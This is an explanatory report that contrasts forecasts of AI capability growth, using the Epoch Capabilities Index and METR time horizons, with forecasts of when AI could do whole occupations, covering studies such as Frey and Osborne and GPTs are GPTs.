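# Forecasting AI capability growth and forecasting when AI can do human jobs

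## What does each forecast predict?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) mostly make one of two kinds of forecast. A capability growth forecast predicts how fast AI performance will rise on a general scale, such as an index that combines many tests. A job automation forecast predicts the date by which AI could do all the work of an occupation, whether or not any employer uses it. The two are easy to confuse because people argue about both using the same AI models and often the same test results.

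A model can score far higher on a capability benchmark than on a test of real work, as results from autumn 2026 show. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, lists the same model at 20.83% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. This means that human evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's on about one in five projects.

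The freelance record rose from 15.8% of projects in July to 41.3% on 10 November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Those records come from different models and months than Astra's mathematics score, so it is fairer to compare that score with Astra's own freelance result. Fable 5.2 allows a second comparison within one model. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewrote it so that a computer can check every step) in 30 hours. In the ranking from the day after that announcement, Fable 5.2 fell short of the human freelancer on 58.7% of projects.

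One system can score 98% on a very hard mathematics test and still complete only 21% of freelance projects that people do for a median fee of $200. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a mathematics answer is either right or wrong, while a freelance project can fail for reasons such as a house changing shape between two views of the same 3D model.

### Five events that people run together

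Both tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark reaches saturation when the top scores come so near the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another, and OpenAI claims that Astra has brought FrontierMath Tier 4 to that point. A rising benchmark score is one of five events that discussions of AI and work tend to merge:

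1. A benchmark score rises.
2. AI becomes able to do a task, which is one piece of work with a result.
3. AI becomes able to do a whole occupation (the set of tasks and responsibilities that one kind of worker holds) as well as the worker and more cheaply.
4. Employers adopt the AI, which means that they have it do the work.
5. Employment changes: more or fewer people hold the occupation, or their hours and pay move.

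A capability growth forecast predicts how AI's scores will rise. A job automation forecast predicts when AI will be able to do a whole occupation well enough and cheaply enough. Adoption and employment need separate forecasts, with assumptions about costs, customers and law that the other two can leave out. Researchers have also rated how well AI could do many individual tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed that literature in the GPT-4 period and found that only surveys of experts gave dates.

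The evidence so far suggests that one event does not reliably lead to the next, starting with the step from scores to tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its general capability index.

The claim that "AI can do a task" is vague until someone specifies the task and the conditions. Epoch AI's definition of a task, "a unit of work activity that produces output", comes from labor economics. It covers a single calculation, and would also cover a freelance project that takes people 29 hours on average.

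The claim is also never about a model alone. A model works inside a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. For the July round of the Remote Labor Index, which Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes in some detail, the testers gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent played the demanding client: it opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. The testers capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Take away the second agent or cut the budget, and the same model would probably finish fewer projects. The caps matter for feasibility as well, since a system that needs $150 to do a $200 job has a much thinner case than one that needs $5. (A cap is a ceiling,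 so actual spending may have been lower.)

Being able to do tasks is also different from being able to do an occupation. Each project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a written brief and all the input files. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says the benchmark excludes physical labor, work that involves dealing directly with clients, and work whose success takes a long time to show. A perfect score would therefore show only that AI can complete projects of this kind. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this benchmark and two similar ones to track real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over all the work of a digital profession.

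When one person forecasts both when AI can do certain tasks and when it can do their whole job, the dates can differ by years. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing each of three tasks from his work to his satisfaction. His estimates were around late 2027 for rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, mid-2028 for moving a finished article onto two publishing platforms, and late 2028 or early 2029 for writing an article. He expected to keep working after that, spending more of his time on whatever AI still did badly, for what he guessed would be a handful of years. The three tasks were only a sample of his job, and he hadn't chosen them as the hardest parts. He says these are rough estimates about his own work.

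Whether a forecast date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) also covers jobs depends on how AGI is defined. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines it as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. The essay describes Fable 5.2 as almost meeting this definition, but adds that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

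There is a further gap between feasibility and adoption, and it has little to do with AI research. Manning points out in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* that employers may first have to train staff, rearrange their processes or buy equipment. Employment is even harder to predict from anything earlier in the list. Manning gives the example of copy editing. If AI lets copy editors work faster, they may earn more by taking on more assignments, or less because the price of an assignment drops. The outcome depends partly on how much more copy editing customers buy when the price falls.

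Employment can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Netherlands had 62,000 fewer self-employed workers than a year earlier, mainly because the authorities had tightened checks on sham self-employment.

The five events also don't have to happen in the order listed. Employers adopt AI for single tasks long before it can do a whole occupation, and labor markets react to that. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. It came out on the same day as the ranking in which the best model still failed most freelance commissions.

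An occupation can shrink even if no machine can do its tasks. Manning gives the example of the electric lightbulb, which lit streets in a different way and made the work of lighting gas lamps unnecessary.

### A rate and a threshold date

The two forecasts also differ in form. A capability growth forecast gives a rate, such as points gained per year on an index or the number of months for a score to double. Its scale has no upper limit. A single benchmark stops at 100%, but researchers who track progress for years add harder tests as the old ones saturate, so the index keeps rising.

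A job automation forecast gives the date at which a threshold is crossed. Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that capability today is *C*, that it grows by *g* points a year, and that AI can do a certain occupation once capability reaches the level *θ*. The waiting time in years is then

*T* = (*θ* − *C*) / *g*

Forecasters of capability growth can read the current capability level, *C*, off the index today, and they focus on estimating its growth rate, *g*. Forecasting the date when AI can do a job also requires *θ*, the capability level at which AI can do that job. Nobody has identified this level on any capability scale for the work of a paralegal or a nurse.

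Suppose the index is certain to rise by exactly ten points a year. A forecaster who can place the threshold only within a 60-point range can then predict only a six-year range for when the index will reach it, and more data on the trend will not narrow that range. At 30 points a year, the same 60-point range would span only two years, so very fast growth would make disagreements about thresholds less important.

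Even this picture is simplified, because it assumes that each occupation has one threshold on the general scale. An index combines many abilities into one number, and an occupation may depend on an ability that hardly affects that number. Two models with equal scores could then differ in whether they can do the job. Price also matters, because a model may be good enough for an occupation before it is cheap enough to run.

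### The payroll clerk

A hypothetical payroll clerk at a mid-sized firm has five tasks: entering hours from timesheets, calculating pay and deductions, preparing payslips and the bank file, answering written questions from staff, and settling discrepancies. A discrepancy arises when a timesheet, a contract and a supervisor's memory don't match. To settle one, the clerk has to call the supervisor, know that the warehouse crew swaps shifts without telling anyone, decide whom to believe, and answer for the decision if it is wrong.

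Suppose the best AI system scores 40 on a general index today and can do only one of the five tasks, the calculating, well and cheaply enough. A forecaster predicts that the score will grow by 20 points a year. Two years later it is 80, so the capability growth forecast was right. AI can now also enter hours, prepare payslips and answer questions well and cheaply enough, which makes four tasks out of five. It still cannot do the job, because the firm needs a person to settle discrepancies.

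The fifth task will become feasible in three months if it requires a score of 85, in two years if it requires 120, and in eleven years if it requires 300. The record from 40 to 80 fits all three possibilities equally well.

Counting the tasks AI can already do isn't a reliable way to predict when it will be able to do the last one. AI became able to do three tasks in two years, but predicting that the last will take about eight months assumes that the tasks are evenly spaced along the scale. Nothing in the example gives a reason to think so, and real jobs usually don't either. The index may contain no test that resembles a phone call to a supervisor, in which case the score could pass 300 and we still wouldn't know when AI could do the clerk's job.

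If a firm employs five such clerks, and each spends a fifth of the week on discrepancies, one clerk could now handle them all. The firm might cut the other four posts, even though AI still cannot do the occupation. It might also keep all five clerks and have them look into errors that it used to let pass, or change nothing because connecting the AI to its old payroll software would cost more than it would save. A forecaster could predict both the index and the date when AI can do the fifth task exactly, and still not know which the firm would choose.

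## How is the growth of general AI capability measured and projected?

Models eventually score near the maximum on any single benchmark, so researchers have built two scales that can be used to distinguish between models for longer. One combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number per model, and the other measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Most forecasters extrapolate the trends on these scales. Some instead project what drives the trends, mainly computing power and better algorithms.

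### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which is designed to compare models of different generations even though they rarely have a useful test in common. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and recent models get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older and much easier test, so neither test can measure the gap between the two generations.

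The method estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks at the same time. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems.

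Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2. Under the formula, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, a model at that difficulty scores 50%, and models one, two and three units above it score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Each step is an equal gain in capability, but scores saturate near 100%, so the last step adds less than one correct answer on a test of 50 problems.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This method can compare two models with no benchmarks in common if each shares benchmarks with a third model.

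The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The public index uses two models as reference points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the data. A point is therefore defined only as one twentieth of the gap between those two models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart.

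The scores rise steadily over time, and the method does not force this result because the fit does not use release dates. Ho and colleagues found that the best available score rose by 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Converted using the distance between the two reference models, that is about 13 points a year on the public scale.

Epoch AI later estimated the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year. The record score rose from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 90% interval for the last score is 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

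Epoch AI also found that growth sped up, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same change, a 1.95-fold acceleration in the spring of 2024. But their detection procedure also found an acceleration, on average, 38% of the time in simulated data that contained none. Better evidence comes from METR's separate series, described below, which also sped up in 2024, by about 40%.

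Using the index means assuming that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say outright that this assumption is false, but they use it because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well. It predicts some scores badly. For example, several Claude models do better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse than expected on GeoBench, which tests more than text. The set of benchmarks is weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, and the score leaves out speed and price. Anyone who extrapolates the index assumes that future models will keep improving on roughly this mixture of tests.

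Ho and colleagues extended the trend of 0.55 units a year and projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, which would take three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They call the forecast naive because it does not account for the causes of the growth.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit: the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length here indicates how hard the task is, not how long the AI spends on it. AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

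METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. A model inside a scaffold then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

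For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula for the chance *p* that a model completes a task of length *t*:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Fitting the curve gives *h* and *β*. The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1 and a smaller fraction if the curve is flatter. GPT-5's time horizons in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread.

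A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns against reading a horizon as a claim about whole jobs.

The table gives the series for some of the models that extended the record. The first five rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the January 2026 update of METR's tasks. The Opus 4.6 figure is the one Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last row follows Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

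| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
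| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

### How quickly does the horizon double?

The final step is to plot the logarithm of each record horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. METR tested other shapes in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line on the ordinary scale or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It saw no sign of a slowdown, so it had no basis for fitting a curve that levels off.

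The doubling time depends heavily on which models and tasks are included in the fit. These are METR's figures from January 2026, with the yearly growth each implies.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | new suite, older estimates for early models | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | old suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | new suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
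| Since 2024 | old suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | new suite | 89 days | 17 times |

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the long-run figure at about 210 days. Metavert gives 129 days for a later METR fit, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

Part of the spread comes from disagreement about whether progress sped up in 2024, and the rest comes from the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but that the larger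 suite is still an improvement.

These differences grow quickly in a projection. If we start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196.5 days gives 19 hours after one year and 70 hours after two. A doubling time of 89 days gives about 93 hours after one year and about 1,600 after two. A forecaster using the slower rate would therefore expect AI to handle tasks that take a person just under two working weeks after two years, while a forecaster using the faster rate would expect tasks of about forty weeks.

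A constant doubling time also treats every doubling as an equal step, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models may have crossed the shorter range quickly partly because its tasks are similarly difficult for AI, rather than because the models improved quickly. Above 30 minutes, Fithian finds that the relation is close to linear again, so this objection is weaker for the recent part of the trend.

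### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR can place a model on its scale only if the task suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimated times for the rest. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to show where its curve crosses 50%, so that point depends on the shape of curve METR chose. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

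One of METR's checks shows that results can be odd near that limit. The analyst altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

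The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked in a similar way. METR's software penalized steep curves (a technique called regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Metavert, the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

Even the corrected figure depends on several debatable choices. The horizon of Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 11 minutes if only METR's private tasks are counted. The human times are also noisy. About one in five is off by more than a factor of three, and allowing for this might lower the model's horizon by 25 to 40%. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried reduced recent models' 50% horizons but kept them within the published intervals. These adjustments would also tend to lengthen the doubling time, because they change earlier models' horizons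 less.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. That seems right if we consider only the time horizon, because an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is consistent with either almost no progress since Opus 4.5 or a twelvefold jump in under three months.

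### What happens when the tests run out

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how briefly a benchmark can be useful to forecasters. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues ranked it among the hardest benchmarks in their data. They suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of such tests, because few models had scored much above zero and it is hard to tell from a score near zero how much further a model has to go. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, and scores near the maximum are also hard to learn from. Forecasters could learn much from the test only while scores were in the middle of the range, which lasted less than a year.

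When researchers move to a harder benchmark, they need a way to link its scores to those from the old one. The ECI links them using models tested on both. In its study of whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI instead pools answers to individual questions from several mathematics tests, including all tiers of FrontierMath, into one index.

Joining scales can change earlier scores. Epoch AI recalculates the whole ECI as it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia notes that this can shift earlier scores by a few points. METR's change of tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old tasks to 214 on the new ones, which is above the 173 minutes measured for its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on the old tasks. A forecast made on one version of a scale and checked on the next may therefore seem right or wrong only because the scale changed.

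METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes press coverage of them. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks ease the ceiling problem, but adding open-ended work also changes what the scale measures.

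### Projecting from compute and algorithms

Extending a trend line gives no warning of when it might bend. A forecaster can instead model the inputs. Ho and colleagues do this with a second formula, which relates a model's capability to *F*, the number of calculations used to train it:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra computing power, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. They then calculated *b* for the leading models, and it rose by about 0.30 a year. At that pace, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls roughly sixfold every year.

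According to the two formulas together, better algorithms account for about 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year. The other 0.25 has to come from more computing power, which would need to multiply by about 4.5 each year to supply it. If computing power only doubled each year, capability would rise by about 0.41 units a year, roughly a quarter more slowly. If computing power stopped growing, capability would rise by about 0.30 units a year.

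That answer is useful because forecasters can use it to estimate how a shortage of chips or electricity would change the forecast. But the numbers are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly saving in computing power range from none to fiftyfold, depending on the Llama generation. The formula also assumes that *k* stays fixed, but a new algorithm might help large models more than small ones.

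In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended the trends in inputs to AI development (computing power, electricity and training data) to 2030. It judged that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks, then projected AI performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. The projection assumes that investment keeps growing exponentially, so it would fail if investors lost interest, even without technical problems.

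Trends in the inputs to AI development give reasons to expect either a slowdown or a speed-up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast trend since 2024 will ease in 2026 or 2027. Its argument is based largely on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. Developers could quickly multiply the computing used for reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a sizable share, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

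The argument for a speed-up is that AI now helps to develop better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports its main result, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A major piece of evidence was a plot of test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. The slope of the plot roughly doubles around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

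Scores of released models show much less acceleration. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the public ECI record rose by 12.5 points in ten months, or just under 15 points a year, which is close to the earlier rate. OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from one step up. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, though they do so only for one company, on one plot. Still, a forecaster who relies on public scores should expect to notice an acceleration late.

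### How have past forecasts done?

People also forecast capability by judgment. They look at the trend, decide how far to trust it, and give a median estimate with a range around it. Panels collect these forecasts from many people and usually report the median. The method depends on forecasters recognizing when the past trend is a poor guide to the future, and their record on that is mixed.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest measured time horizon would reach a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The longest at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year, but she allowed for a faster trend. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks. By early March she called her software forecasts much too conservative, while stressing how uncertain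 the Opus 4.6 estimate was. In May the estimate for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, passed her 20th percentile with more than seven months left in the year. METR's old tasks can't show whether a model has passed her median.

Simple extrapolation from 2024 would also have underestimated progress, though only slightly. When Ho and colleagues extended the ECI trend from the start of September 2024, their predictions for the following year were too low because reasoning models arrived just after that date. They had picked the date as the hardest possible test, so a typical error would probably be smaller.

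Forecasts for 2025 that assumed a sharp acceleration were too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He judged that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, missed by more on this measure. One of its curves, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. Commenters in tdo's thread compared this with GPT-5's 25 minutes. They also noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, was about 75%, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of August. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. *AI 2027* looks better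 on how much AI speeds up AI research, where Mowshowitz reads METR's finding at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

Forecasts that extended the earlier trend tended to be too low, and those that assumed a sharp acceleration in 2025 were too high. These are only a handful of cases, and several share the same METR data, but they suggest that a forecaster can estimate the recent growth rate about right and still miss a change in it.

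Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's chart and the ECI greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap has been growing. His evidence includes internal OpenAI records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of about two to four hours, or slightly less, for OpenAI's own work, months after METR's benchmark had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours.

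The mismatch is a problem for forecasters who treat METR's benchmark as a measure of everyday research. It doesn't make METR's measurements wrong, because METR never claimed that its time horizon would apply to all work. The growth rate in OpenAI's records is harder to interpret because, according to iXBT, the company warned that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If staff gave them harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate the models' improvement.

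## How do researchers estimate which jobs AI could do, and when?

Economists have mostly started from jobs rather than from trends in AI capability, which don't show what a particular job requires. They take a list of the tasks workers do and ask whether AI could do each one. Most use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that splits about a thousand occupations into roughly 19,000 tasks.

In its review of this work, Epoch AI said a good forecast should answer questions such as "When will AI improve productivity by X% on task T?" No method could do this, and most only rank jobs or tasks by how open they are to automation. Studies of actual use, of costs and of AI's performance on real work come closer to giving a date, in roughly that order.

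### The 47% figure

Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization, which is the most quoted number in this field. They began with the 70 occupations they felt surest about. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read each occupation's O\*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform its tasks, given enough data. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought every task could be automated and 0 otherwise.

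Next they picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent what they saw as the remaining engineering bottlenecks. Three concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces). Two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others). An algorithm learned how the nine ratings, *x*, related to the 70 labels, and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability:

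*P*(automatable) = σ(*f*(*x*))

Here σ is the same logistic function that the ECI uses, and *f* is a flexible curve fitted to the labels. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. High-risk occupations employed 47% of workers, medium-risk ones 19% and low-risk ones 33%.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of people working in occupations that scored above a chosen cutoff, and a different cutoff would give a different share. It isn't an estimate of how many jobs will disappear, which they explicitly declined to make.

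They tested the algorithm by training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half. It scored almost 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That is good evidence that their labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that the labels were correct. If the group had misjudged what computers could do, the algorithm would have repeated the error in the 632 unlabelled occupations.

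Frey and Osborne gave only a loose timeframe for their 47% estimate: "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-probability jobs automated first, but they didn't calculate when a job with a probability of, say, 0.9 would be automated.

Later researchers who rated individual tasks found far fewer jobs at high risk. In 2016, for example, Arntz and colleagues estimated the share at 9% across OECD countries, according to Epoch AI's review.

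### How well did the ranking predict employment?

*Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, compares the risk scores with changes in employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. Occupations with higher scores were only slightly more likely to shrink. The correlation was 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, which ITIF lists as most at risk, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, listed as least at risk, shrank by 8.9%.

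Michael Handel, a sociologist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined growth in occupations that widely cited works on automation had described as highly vulnerable. The Department of Labor's summary of his 2022 article reports "little evidence of dramatic trends". According to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the 11 occupations he identified as at risk from AI grew by 13.9% on average between 2008 and 2018, and employment of interpreters and translators grew by 49.4%. Half of that period was before Frey and Osborne's study and nearly all of it was before large language models, so these figures are weak evidence about translators now.

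These comparisons are strong evidence against reading the 47% as a forecast of job losses. They are a weaker test of Frey and Osborne's claim that the work could be automated, because software might have been able to do an underwriter's whole job by 2021 while insurers kept hiring underwriters. Frey and Osborne's two-decade period also runs until 2033.

Other researchers have come closer to testing the claim itself by using O\*NET's survey question on how automated each job is. Epoch AI reports that jobs with higher Frey and Osborne scores did become more automated by this measure. But the scores did not help predict automation once researchers accounted for simpler facts, such as whether equipment sets the pace of the work. This suggests that the scores mostly identified jobs suited to older kinds of machinery.

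Frey and Osborne's clearest mistake was to think that creative work would protect scientists and engineers from automation. They used mathematicians as an example, but ten years later another team rated mathematicians among the occupations most exposed to language models.

### Could AI halve the time a task takes?

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) asked whether access to a language model could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. This was a more modest question than Frey and Osborne's. Raters put each task in one of three groups.

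- **E0:** the model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality.
- **E1:** the model alone, in a plain chat window, can halve the time.
- **E2:** the model alone can't halve the time, but software built around it could.

The occupation's exposure is then the share of its tasks that count as exposed. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET labels core twice the weight of those it labels supplemental. Since nobody knew how much of the E2 software would be built, they calculated three measures of exposure. *α* counts only E1 tasks, *β* also counts E2 tasks at half weight, and *ζ* counts both in full.

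For the payroll clerk described earlier, suppose that answering written questions is E1, settling discrepancies is E0, and the other three tasks are E2. If preparing payslips is supplemental and the rest are core, the weights sum to 9. Then *α* is 2/9, or 22%, *β* is 4.5/9, or 50%, and *ζ* is 7/9, or 78%. The firm still needs a clerk because someone has to settle discrepancies, but none of these measures accounts for that.

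The choice of measure matters a great deal in the real data too.

| Measure | Average exposure, human raters | Average exposure, GPT-4 as rater | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* (model alone) | 14% | 14% | about 3% |
| *β* (half of E2) | 30% | 34% | about 19% |
| *ζ* (all of E2) | 46% | 55% | up to 49% |

The 19% estimate became a headline figure, along with the finding that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. But the estimate ranges from 3% to 49%, depending entirely on how one counts software that mostly did not exist yet. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives nearly as wide a range, from 1.8% of jobs to just over 46%.

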